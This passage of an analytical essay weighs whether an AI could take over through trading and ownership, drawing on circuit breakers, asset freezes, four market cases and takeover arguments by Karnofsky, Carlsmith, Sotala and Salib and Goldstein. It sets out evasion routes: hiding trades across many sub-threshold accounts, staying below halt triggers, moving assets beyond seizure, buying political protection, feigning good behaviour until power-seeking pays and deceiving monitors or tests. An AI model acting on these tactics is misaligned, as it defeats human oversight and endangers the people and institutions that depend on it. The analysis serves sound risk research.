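| 50% | 6% | 0.02% |

Original owners who capture less than all of the growth would eventually lose control, as people sometimes argue, but how long that takes depends on how much goes to newcomers. If newcomers get 1% of the growth on the original owners' wealth in each doubling, the owners still have most of the world's wealth after 30 doublings, which would multiply the total by about a billion. If newcomers get 50%, the owners lose their majority after three doublings.

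Newcomers might get less than they do today, because AI could make existing money more useful. Talent is hard to buy today. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and had billions to spend on it, but SpaceX has launched far more rockets. Part of the reason is that a brilliant engineer may turn down any offer and can only do one job at a time. An owner could run as many copies of a brilliant AI engineer as she could afford. A founder with a good idea and no money would then have little advantage over a rich investor, who could have AIs try hundreds of ideas.

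On this view, capital would matter more after AGI than it does now. Wealth would stay with whoever had it when AI took over most work, and people with only their labor to sell would lose both their income and their bargaining power. Humans would still own the economy, but most would own very little of it. The argument is weaker if a few AI companies keep their best systems for themselves, because other investors could not buy equally capable AI.

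The comparison with the aristocracy is also incomplete because the people who replaced the landowners were human. Humanity as a whole would lose its wealth only if the newcomers were AIs, which cannot yet legally own anything.

Ownership may also give people less control than they expect. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* reports that the economist Tyler Cowen, responding to Kulveit and colleagues, assumed that people would own the AIs and therefore control them. The paper replies that many owners will let their AIs act independently because this works better, and that owners who don't will lose business to those who do. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do. If an AI ran the company in ways no person could follow, shareholders could still dismiss it, but they would have trouble telling whether they should.

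### Does competition remove the owner?

The argument that competition pushes people out applies better to workers than to owners. Suppose two firms each spend $10,000 a month on staff. One hires a person for $5,000 and five AI workers for $1,000 each, while the other hires ten AI workers. If the person does as much as one AI worker, the first firm produces six units of work and the second ten. The first firm will probably go out of business. But both firms can have human owners, and an owner who sets broad goals and collects dividends doesn't slow either firm down.

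Each owner wants to stay rich, so owners would also try to keep their power without needing to coordinate. An AI told to make its owner as powerful as possible could compete just as hard as one told only to make the firm grow. The cost of supporting everyone would also fall as a share of output. After seven doublings, everything people consume today would be less than 1% of the total, although land and energy might become more expensive.

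This reply depends on AIs doing what their owners ask. If checking this takes a month of testing before each new system is used, owners who skip the testing will move faster. A single delay might not set a careful owner back much, but if every new generation of AI needed the same delay, careful owners would fall further behind each time, and more of the economy would go to people who were not sure they controlled their own systems.

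*Why do we need social singularity?* makes a different criticism of gradual disempowerment, which is that the scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out feedback that would slow it down. For instance, workers might strike, or voters might elect a government that bans some uses of AI. People might also react to what they expect from AI long before it produces much of the world's output, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

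This is a good reason to doubt a smooth curve like the one in the table, but a weaker reason to expect a good outcome, because conflict could also lead governments to automate their armies sooner. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, but they expect AI firms to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. They describe this in general terms, and a commenter on their paper wanted more concrete scenarios and more evidence.

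### Each step pays

Unlike a takeover through the markets, growth through production would be easy to see. It would appear in figures for electricity use, employment and company profits years before AI firms produced half of the economy's output.

Firms would still have reason to replace workers with AI even if they foresaw the loss of customers. Suppose a firm can replace 1,000 workers who earn $50,000 each with AI that costs $10 million a year. It saves $40 million. The workers have up to $50 million less to spend, but if the firm receives a thousandth of all consumer spending, its own sales fall by at most about $50,000. Almost all of the lost spending falls on other firms. If every firm does the same, each loses customers, and any firm that refuses loses the same customers while paying higher wages.

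Kulveit and colleagues point out that people may also react in ways that speed up the change. If students expect AI to do a job by the time they graduate, fewer of them will train for it. Employers who want to hire a person will then find fewer good candidates, which gives them another reason to use AI.

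## Whether humans could halt or reverse it in time

An AI that grew rich by trading or running firms would still have to keep its gains once people responded. A program can place an order in a few millionths of a second, while a lawsuit can take years. That gap doesn't make it certain that people would respond too late, because placing an order is only one of four things that take time.

| Clock | What it measures | Typical time |
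|---|---|---|
| Trading | Placing and filling an order | Microseconds to days |
| Settlement | Exchanging the shares for the money | One business day in the US, two in the UK |
| Detection | Noticing that something is wrong | Seconds to years |
| Legal action | Freezing assets, or winning a case about them | Days to years |

An AI can trade faster than people can, but its trades settle on the same schedule as everyone else's. Britain plans to shorten that schedule to one business day in October 2027. Whether people would notice in time depends on how the AI made its money. An AI that made $10 billion in an afternoon by crashing the market would attract attention before it received the money, but one that made the same sum over a year in calm markets might attract none.

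### Automatic halts

American exchanges stop trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. After 3:25 p.m., only the 20% rule applies. These circuit breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread.

A separate rule limits price swings in individual stocks. During most of the day, a large company's shares can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in those shares stops for at least five minutes.

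British rules require every exchange to be able to halt trading after a large price move, but Britain has no market-wide trigger like the American one. If a share's price moves too far, the London Stock Exchange pauses normal trading in that share and holds an auction, usually for about five minutes, in which it collects orders and matches them at one price.

British rules also require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch, which immediately cancels all their unfilled orders. American brokers must automatically check orders before they reach an exchange and block any that are too large or look like mistakes. Neither measure reverses completed trades, so a firm that uses its kill switch still owns whatever its program bought.

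A careful AI would rarely trigger any of these halts. Under the square-root law, buying a tenth of a day's volume moves a share's price by about 0.6% if the price typically moves 2% a day. The law is unreliable for larger orders, but taken literally, it implies that a 5% move requires more than six days' worth of volume. The hypothetical AI that made $150 billion a year from perfect foresight never traded more than a tenth of the volume in any share.

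People can also close a market deliberately. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can suspend trading in one company's shares for up to ten business days and, unless the president objects, on a whole exchange for up to 90 days. The law therefore partly allows what the reader described in 2014, when they wrote that the world would sooner shut its stock markets than let one actor dominate them. The New York Stock Exchange closed for more than four months in 1914, at the start of the First World War. But closing a market also stops everyone else from selling, and the AI would keep the shares it already had.

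### Cancelled trades and frozen assets

American exchanges can cancel a trade if its price was clearly a mistake, and a trader normally has to ask within 30 minutes. British exchanges must also be able to cancel trades in exceptional cases. A purchase close to the market price is not a mistake, even if the buyer knew far more than the seller, so these rules would not reverse most of a superior trader's profits.

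The delay before a trade settles gives people a little more time to intervene. Until then, the buyer has only a promise of the shares. Afterward she owns them, and taking them back generally requires a court or a new law. A Bitcoin payment, by contrast, becomes practically irreversible after about an hour, and no company can cancel it. But police can take Bitcoin if they obtain the secret key, and companies that issue digital dollars can freeze them.

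A freeze stops an owner from selling or spending an asset but leaves her legal title in place. American and British courts can freeze assets before the owner hears about the case, often within days, if someone shows good reason to suspect wrongdoing. Governments can act faster through sanctions. The American president can block property without going to court, but the main law for this covers threats that come substantially from abroad and property in which a foreigner has an interest. If an American company held money for an AI built in America, the government might have to go to court instead.

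### Four cases

#### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, a fund began selling about $4.1 billion of futures on the S&P 500 through a program that ignored the price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them. The futures fell by more than 5% in under five minutes, until an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading for five seconds. The price then started to recover.

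The pause was short, but it gave buyers time to return. It didn't cover individual shares, some of which traded for one cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices were at least 60% away from where they had been shortly before, but they let less extreme trades stand, including purchases at half price.

The market's software responded to the fall in prices within seconds, but regulators took almost five months to publish a full account of the crash. Nearly five years passed before American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with contributing to it by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing, though how much he contributed to the crash remains disputed.

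#### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers but forgot the last one, where an old program started running. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the program made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes and left Knight holding billions of dollars of shares it didn't want. The firm lost about $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

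Knight had every reason to stop the program and full legal control over it. But its staff didn't know what was wrong, and they made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. An automatic email system had sent 97 messages about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

American shares took three business days to settle at the time, which left plenty of time to reverse Knight's trades. Exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, because the rules adopted after the Flash Crash didn't cover smaller price moves. Knight asked for more cancellations, but the SEC's chair refused. A settlement delay therefore helps only if someone has both the power and a reason to cancel the trades.

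#### Nickel in London

Early on March 8, 2022, the price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange more than doubled in a few hours, to over $100,000 a tonne. A large Chinese producer had bet that the price would fall, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made buyers worry about supply. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority later found that junior staff on the early shift had suspended the exchange's automatic price limits.

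The LME stopped nickel trading at 8:15 a.m. About four hours later, it cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, worth roughly $12 billion. It argued that the new prices would have forced its members to post almost $20 billion in extra deposits and bankrupted several of them.

Nobody had accused the buyers of wrongdoing when the London Metal Exchange (LME) cancelled their trades. The hedge fund Elliott sued for $456 million in lost profit, but English courts ruled for the exchange in 2023 and again on appeal in 2024. The FCA fined the LME £9.2 million in 2025 for failing to prepare for such a crisis, but the trades stayed cancelled. The Hunt brothers had lost their silver corner after an exchange changed its rules for future trades, whereas the LME undid completed ones.

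#### Russia's reserves

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022. Within four days, the United States, the European Union, Britain and other allies had barred transactions with Russia's central bank. Russia lost the use of about $300 billion, roughly half of its reserves. Much of this was at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for other institutions. More than three years later, Russia still legally owned the assets but could not spend them.

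In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, most of it held at Euroclear, a Belgian company. Russia had a large army and nuclear weapons but could not make Euroclear carry out its instructions. An AI with the same amount in Western accounts would be in a weaker position than Russia if governments knew the accounts belonged to it.

The freeze also had limits. Russia kept its Chinese currency and the gold in its own vaults, and it continued to sell oil and fight the war. Privately held wealth was harder to find. In their first 100 days, a group of allied governments froze about $30 billion belonging to sanctioned Russians, a tenth of the central bank assets frozen, even though they started with a list of names.

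| Case | Speed | Response | What people undid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Futures fell over 5% in under five minutes | A five-second pause, then some cancellations | More than 20,000 trades at extreme prices |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | $460 million lost in 45 minutes | Staff eventually stopped the program | Trades in six shares |
| LME nickel, 2022 | Price more than doubled in hours | A halt, then cancellation about four hours later | All trades since midnight, about $12 billion |
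| Russia's reserves, 2022 | Built up over many years | A freeze within four days | Use of about $300 billion, but not ownership |

The nickel and Russian cases are the best evidence that people could reverse an economic takeover. The buyers of nickel had valid trades and Russia had valid deposits, but these had value only while an exchange, bank or government honored them. In both cases, though, the people responding knew exactly which trades or accounts to act on.

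### When nothing looks wrong

A patient AI could trade in small amounts through many accounts. Ownership disclosure rules would not reveal it if each account's nominal owner stayed below the reporting threshold and nobody connected them. Each account could also look like it belonged to an ordinary good investor.

Suppose an AI has 100 accounts with independent results, each with a Sharpe ratio of 1. As before, ruling out luck from a single account would take about four years. The combined accounts have a Sharpe ratio of 10, because their total return is 100 times that of one account while its typical variation is only ten times as large. Someone who added up the results could rule out luck in ten trading days.

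Regulators have much of the data they would need to trace an AI's trading across many accounts. British firms must report each trade by the end of the next business day, with codes for the client and for any algorithm that made the decision. A large American database records orders in shares and options, although since 2025 it has not had to include individual customers' names. Investigators would find it harder to work out which of many millions of accounts to combine. If they picked the 100 accounts with the best records, they would find a large total profit even if every trader had been guessing.

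The AI might not need to hide its profits. With an edge of 0.5% in every share, it would earn less in a year than Jane Street did in 2024. An ordinary hedge fund could report profits like these to its investors and the tax authorities, and people would have no obvious reason to ask whether the fund's managers still made the decisions.

Even someone watching a model directly may misjudge it. Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, points out that if a tiny price change made a trading model suddenly switch from buying to selling, a person would find it extremely hard to tell a mistake from an important discovery.

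Delays can also continue after someone discovers the problem. In June 2026, an AI agent gained access to an online portal of Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people. Its developer discovered this in August and told the government in September, two to four months after it happened. In four months, an AI with perfect foresight about share prices could make about $50 billion, and one with a 0.5% edge could make about $4 billion. Market regulators can be even slower, as in the Jane Street case.

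Even after a late discovery, a court or government could freeze nearly all of the AI's $50 billion in a week if the money were still in shares and deposits. The AI would keep what it had moved out of reach, such as cryptocurrency, assets in a friendly country or computers that nobody could find. It would also keep the benefits of what it had already paid for, including research and political favors.

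The AI could accumulate money in secret, but to gain control it would have to buy companies, hire people and influence governments, and each of these would give somebody a chance to notice. The risk of being noticed is a serious problem for an AI that wants to take over a large economy within a few years, but less so for one that needs only a few billion dollars for something else.

Once people understood what was happening, they might find that the AI had broken no law. Governments can change the law quickly if they agree that they must. On a Saturday in April 2025, the British Parliament met and passed a law that day letting the government direct the operations of British Steel, which belonged to the Chinese company Jingye. The owner was known and the furnaces were in England, so the government could enforce the law immediately. A law against an AI would be harder to enforce if its assets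 were in 50 countries and some of those countries refused to help.

People might also hesitate to shut the AI down because they had come to depend on it. Hall says a better trading program would attract money until its human competitors left the market, as happened with trading on economic news. If such a program did most of the trading, switching it off could leave the market with too few traders.

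### What the authorities fear

Financial authorities have started to plan for autonomous AI, mostly because they worry about unstable markets. Jonathan Hall sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system. In a 2024 speech, he imagined two trading programs called Val and Flo.

Val is a trading program that looks for mispriced assets. If many firms adopted similar versions, they might all make the same mistake at once. Flo, another trading program, predicts what other traders will do. It might learn to collude with other programs, or to worsen crashes because it profits from them. Hall wanted firms to test such programs thoroughly, train them on the regulator's rules, limit their losses and keep a kill switch.

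Hall also retold the story of the paperclip maximizer, an AI that copies itself so that nobody can switch it off and eventually turns the whole universe into paperclips. He used it to explain what happens when someone gives a program the wrong goal. His warning that a program might learn to avoid getting caught instead of learning to obey the rules is more relevant to markets, but he did not discuss a program that trades to gain control of an economy.

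Hall later told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was again warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*), much the same dangers as in 2024.

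In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, questioned whether the existing rules would be enough. She thought it was probably unrealistic to have a person involved in everything an agent does. If an agent made 10,000 trades a day and a person took 30 seconds to check each one, checking a day's trades would take 83 hours.

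Breeden said the Bank was using simulations built with other central banks to study what makes AI agents copy each other's trades. The work could also examine whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Unlike a single firm's kill switch, such a switch would cover programs at many firms at once.

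Breeden of the Bank of England said agents' objectives might drift from what their owners intended. She also asked what would happen if bad actors obtained the newest capabilities, or if models became harder to evaluate and control, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. She noted that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. Such an AI could pass a regulator's simulation and still misbehave in the market.

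In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (2026), which coordinates the financial authorities of 24 countries and jurisdictions, proposed 12 practices for firms that use AI. The practices cover management, testing, cybersecurity and outside suppliers, and are not legally binding. The board said it had not designed them for the risks that had recently emerged from the most advanced models, though some of the practices would help. The final version, published in October, advised firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must ask a person for approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

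Firms may turn to AI to supervise AI, since people cannot watch everything. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reads the June draft as encouraging this. An AI could watch thousands of accounts and might find a pattern that human investigators would miss. But MSP Advisory's *Response to Consultation* warns that firms may rely on the same models for both controls and trading. If a trading agent found a way to deceive one of these monitors, it could probably deceive the others.

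The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) says recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is to align and control AI agents, individually and in groups. It links this difficulty mainly to cyberattacks, operational failures and firms' dependence on the same technology. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that the Bank's committee expected autonomous systems to move deposits and investments faster, which would leave less time to respond. This could happen even if every system did what its owner wanted.

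The committee thought that the most important financial functions had so far made limited use of such agents. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 22% of firms that answered the full set of questions had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 105 firms answered the full set, so about two of them had broadly autonomous agents.

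Two of the measures under discussion would help against a deliberate takeover, though the authorities have other reasons for them. Business Quarter reports that financial institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. That would make it harder for an AI to hide behind many accounts. According to The Legal 500, the FCA also plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses. This could shorten delays like the one over the Medicare portal.

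The authorities worry mainly that many AIs will cause a crisis together, often by accident. An AI that wanted lasting ownership would usually prefer calm markets, because it could trade more cheaply and regulators would have less reason to investigate. Safeguards that respond to falling prices could therefore never affect it, even if they worked perfectly.

### Shorter crises

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann predict in *AI financial crises* (2024) that, because of AI, a financial crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours.

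Their argument starts from a choice every bank faces when markets fall. It can keep its investments and help steady prices, or sell before everyone else does. Suppose selling now would cost a bank $100 million. Keeping the investments would cost nothing if other banks kept theirs, but $2 billion if they sold. The bank should sell if it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the others will.

Human managers need time to gather information, call each other and hold meetings. AI systems could work out within moments what the others are likely to do, especially if they learned from similar data. If they all expected calm, they would keep their investments and the market would recover sooner, but if they expected a run, they would all try to sell at once. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to prevent some small crises and make the large ones more violent.

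Technology has already made bank runs faster, with little help from AI. Customers withdrew $16.7 billion from Washington Mutual in about ten days in September 2008. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion in one day and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning, when regulators closed the bank. These customers used phones and online banking, and many knew each other, so the comparison supports the claim about speed more than the claim about how AIs will reason.

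Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that kill switches would solve the problem, because people may not know how the financial system would work with an important AI turned off. They would rather have central banks build their own AI, connect it to the systems at private banks, and set up emergency loans that start automatically when certain conditions are met. If officials had to meet first, the crisis might be over before the central bank lent the money.

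A short crisis could help an AI with a lot of cash, because it could buy companies' shares from desperate sellers before people had decided what to do. The prices would have to be low enough to make buying worthwhile, but not so low that an exchange cancelled the trades. Automatic loans would help keep prices from falling that far. But an AI that had worked out when the loans would start could buy just beforehand and sell after prices recovered.

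## Economic takeover compared with takeover by force

Force seems to be a more direct route to control than wealth. A government with an army can seize the property of an AI without one, however rich the AI is, and an AI that had defeated every army could use the world's factories without owning them. But the AI would have to prepare its attack without getting caught, and it would probably lose everything if the attack failed.

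| | Economic takeover | Violent takeover |
|---|---|---|
| What it requires | A steady source of profit, people or companies to hold the assets, and governments that honor ownership | Weapons, or control of other people's weapons, and a way to survive the response |
| Speed | 7 to 12 years to reach half of world output, in the earlier growth examples | Perhaps days or weeks once it begins, after months or years of preparation |
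| Visibility | Hard to hide at a large scale, but it can look like ordinary business | Preparation may stay hidden, but the attack does not |
| Reversibility | Governments can freeze or seize assets until they depend too heavily on the owner | Very low if the attack succeeds |
| Dependence on living humans | High, because the AI needs customers, staff and cooperative officials | High until machines can run power plants and factories without people |
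| What happens to people | Anything from great wealth to destitution, depending on who receives the income | Death, injury or coercion |

An AI that killed most people today would soon lose its electricity, because nobody would repair the power lines. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, robots take over the work of the dead, so somebody has to build many robots first. A violent takeover may therefore need much of the industrial growth that an economic one produces. An AI that threatened people instead of killing them could keep them working, but it would have to watch them for sabotage.

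The economic route's slowness matters most if an AI has rivals. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, the AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala (2018) points out that an AI may attack early, even with poor odds, if it expects another AI to move first. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that a rival seizes power. An AI with a 12-year plan to outgrow the economy has only a 7% chance of finishing before that happens. If it could instead attack after one year, with a 10% chance of winning provided the rival hasn't already seized power, its overall chance would be 8%. Without the rival, the 12-year plan would be far better.

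### Why a rich owner can lose everything

Ownership gives control only while courts and police enforce it, and today they would not enforce it for an AI. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that people who make deals with an AI can break them, and that the company that owns the AI can delete the AI or take whatever it earns.

Human owners who could not defend their property by force have often lost it too. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, give the example of Portugal, where the Inquisition targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent, confiscated their assets and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portuguese ones, because they could not collect a debt from someone in the Inquisition's prisons, but the confiscations continued despite the damage to trade.

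Spending money on politics doesn't always protect the spender. In 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia and was funding opposition parties. The authorities arrested him that October, perhaps partly because of that funding. He spent ten years in prison, and a state-owned competitor ended up with the main part of his oil company, Yukos.

An AI might do better by making itself useful to a government before any conflict. Suppose a government could seize $1 trillion of assets from an AI that provides services worth $300 billion a month. If nobody could replace those services for four months, the country would lose $1.2 trillion, more than the government gained. The AI could also pay for private guards, campaign donations and jobs in the districts of important politicians. By the time officials wanted to act against the AI, many voters might object.

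This protection has limits. A government that thinks it is about to lose control of the country may accept a loss of $1.2 trillion, just as Western governments accepted some economic damage when they froze Russia's reserves. The AI also depends on others for electricity and chips. If it relies on one government for protection against the others, that government has power over it.

Wealth alone therefore doesn't give an AI control, but it can make seizing the AI's assets too damaging for anyone to attempt. The AI has to reach that point before governments see it as a threat, and the spending that protects it may alert them.

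### Numbers instead of superintelligence

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs could defeat humanity without being much smarter than people. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that whoever trained the first AI able to do any remote worker's job could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That would be more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves. He argues that the copies could earn money, rent more computers and run more copies.

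Karnofsky mentions trading as one way for the AI copies to earn money. Perfect foresight about share prices might bring in $150 billion a year, but split among 300 million copies, that would be only $500 each. They would earn much more by working. At $50,000 a year each, they would make $15 trillion in total, although that many new workers would push down pay for remote work.

In Karnofsky's account, money helps AIs prepare to take over by force. They use it to buy property and computers where they are safe from being shut down, with human allies as the official owners, and a government might protect them as part of a deal. From there they could build enough military strength to win. Karnofsky argues that people could make this harder by switching off servers, but that doing so probably would not stop the AIs.

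Karnofsky's argument depends heavily on the assumption that AIs around the world would work together against people, and he leaves the reasons for it to another essay. If many companies and governments had AIs with different goals, some of those AIs might do better by helping people than by joining a revolt. Karnofsky replies to the idea of a balance of power by saying that only the total strength of AIs compared with humans matters, but that is true only if the AIs are on the same side.

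The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more cautious about whether an AI that seeks power would get it. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists money as one of 11 factors, which also include secrecy, hacking, computing power, human labor, social influence and destructive capacity. An AI could get money by stealing, investing, selling things or influencing rich people. How much it got would depend on where it started, how capable it was and who competed with it.

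Carlsmith notes that an AI could gain power largely through peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. He also points out that an AI that outperforms the best individual worker might not outperform the best human organizations, which would have AI of their own. After a serious incident, people might recall products, pass laws or ban some systems. But an AI with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release because openly trying to gain power was not yet worth the risk.

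People might also decide that trying to take power back isn't worth it, and agree to share power with the AI. Carlsmith thinks the situation would already be dire by then, since an AI that had gained power against people's wishes would have reason to seek more. An economic takeover could reach this stage without any fighting.

*Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) treats gaining power through the economy as one of several separate paths. An AI might become far more capable suddenly by improving its own hardware or software, or power might shift to AIs gradually as firms automate to save money. The paths can also combine, since an AI that already ran much of the economy could later find a way to become far more capable.

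In his 2018 article, Sotala adds that the AI may not need to escape. A company might put it in charge to keep up with competitors. Or the AI might only give advice, but advice that had never been wrong, so no manager would want to risk their job by ignoring it. In one of his scenarios, Google follows such an adviser until the company is too powerful for society to stop, while the adviser's code secretly sabotages other AI projects. This takeover doesn't require weapons, but the sabotage goes well beyond ordinary competition.

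### Would an AI rather trade than fight?

Salib and Goldstein argue that people could make conflict with AIs less likely by giving them the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Their model starts with AIs having none of these rights. Humans and AIs each choose whether to attack, without knowing what the other will do.

| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
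| **Humans do not attack** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. An attacker gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks too. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

People and AIs can't prevent an attack by signing a peace treaty, because no court would be left to punish whoever broke it. A promise not to switch AIs off would not be reliable either. People would lose whatever the AIs gained from it, so the AIs would expect people to break it. But courts can enforce small deals, such as trading a vaccine design for some computing power. Suppose each deal is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep making deals until one side attacks. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001, more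 than it could have gained from a successful surprise attack.

The model leaves out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed. That is true only if the discount is small. If the two sides make one deal a day and value each year's gains about 20% less than the previous year's, even an endless series of deals is worth only 5,000. An AI that saw a greater than roughly 20% chance of people cancelling its rights in any year would do better to attack. The exact percentage means little because the payoffs are invented, but the AI has to trust that its rights will last.

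Both sides also have to expect peace. If either side thinks the other is about to attack, its best choice is still to attack. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights would help by showing that people intend to cooperate.

Salib and Goldstein describe the "Thucydides Trap", in which a country attacks a rising rival before the rival becomes too strong. They think trade avoids the trap because both sides gain. But if AI-run firms grew from 1% of the economy to nearly half in 12 years, governments might decide in the fourth year that they would never have a better chance to stop the firms, even if trade had made everyone richer.

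A peaceful outcome could also be very unequal. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and in which each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave them more. If the AI instead had a 90% chance of winning, it could expect 72% from war and people only 8%, so it could demand almost everything without fighting. An AI could therefore gain control by spending its profits on military strength, even if it never used that strength.

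Trade also requires people to have something to sell. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, an AI wants to find as many prime numbers as possible and is better than people at everything, but has too few chips. It hires people to look after its servers, because controlling repair robots would use up computing time. If it were short of energy instead, it would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve than to share it, because people need energy too.

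There is some evidence that trade makes conflict less likely. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were among each other's largest trading partners. All of these cases also involved trade between people, who would still need food, work and customers the following year, whereas an AI might eventually need none of these from humans.

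An AI could use its new rights to get rich and then attack from a stronger position. Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful AI without rights would almost certainly attack anyway, so at worst the rights would delay the conflict. Salib and Goldstein would also let courts stop protecting the property of an AI that used its wealth to become more dangerous, and they would not give AIs a right to privacy or a right to copy themselves or make themselves more capable. Their reply is much weaker if people could have controlled the AI without giving it rights. If the chance of an attack without rights was only 5%, letting the AI build a fortune might increase it.

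### Would a lawful takeover be bad?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, objects mainly to AIs seizing power suddenly, by violent or unlawful means and against the wishes of human society. He objects far less to AIs gaining power gradually through legal rights and voluntary trade.

This view rests partly on a prediction that AIs would have little reason to overthrow the economic system if they could become far richer than people by selling their work within it. A billionaire usually has no need to rob a cleaner. But poor people can own things worth taking. European settlers in North America were richer than many of the people they displaced, and still wanted their land.

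The moral argument uses a thought experiment about robots that behave exactly like people and feel happiness and pain as people do, but are made of silicon. If they lawfully came to own most of the world's wealth, it would seem unfair to object only because of what they were made of. The argument is persuasive for those robots, but real AIs might feel nothing, and a rich civilization in which nobody felt anything would have little value. The people who build AIs can also choose the AIs' goals, so they are partly responsible for the result.

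A more practical objection is that lawful trade could leave people unable to support themselves. Suppose a hectare of farmland earns its owner $500 a year from four tonnes of wheat, and an AI offers $5,000 a year to cover it with solar panels. The owner will keep growing wheat only if the price rises by $1,125 a tonne. Someone who eats 200 kilograms of grain a year would then pay an extra $225, about a fifth of the income of a person who lives on $3 a day. If the AI offered $50,000, the extra cost would be more than twice that person's income.

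No one in this example has broken a law or threatened anyone, and the farmer is better off. The people who go hungry had no part in the sale. Governments could prevent this by protecting farmland or giving people money for food, and a very productive economy could easily afford both. But this protection would depend on politics rather than trade, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might lose their political influence once nobody needed their work.

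A lawful takeover could therefore be harmful too. But people would have more time to respond to it than to a violent one, and those who owned land or shares could become very rich.

### When money pays for force

The British East India Company, founded as a trading firm in 1600, gained power through both trade and conquest. In 1757 it defeated the ruler of Bengal, partly by conspiring with one of his generals, and eight years later it gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. By the early 1800s it had an army of more than 200,000, paid for largely by the people it had conquered. But it lacked the force to resist the British government, which took over its territory and army in 1858 after a large rebellion in India.

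In the "classic" takeover Sotala describes, an AI first gathers resources and influence in secret, then strikes. An AI that trades in financial markets could follow a similar plan, using its profits to prepare for an attack. It would not need to own half the world's companies, so profits from trading might be enough to get it started.

Trading profits would not buy a conventional army large enough to win. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2024. An AI that made $13 billion a year from trading would have less than half a percent of that, and even one with perfect foresight about share prices would have about 6%. To win by force, it would have to invent much better weapons, take over existing ones or win over the people who control them.

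People could also use an AI's wealth to seize power. 80,000 Hours describes how a company's leaders might use powerful AI internally to gather enough money and resources for a hostile takeover of other centers of power. Courts would normally protect the leaders' property, so the leaders would avoid the AI's biggest problem as an owner, which is the lack of that protection.

A rich person today would have trouble buying a coup, because many people would have to cooperate. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 0.004%. If AI could do most of the work and the plot needed only 20 people, that chance would rise to 82%. If AI also controlled the weapons, soldiers could no longer block a coup by refusing to obey. 80,000 Hours therefore recommends that military AIs refuse to help with coups and that extreme actions require approval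 from several independent people.

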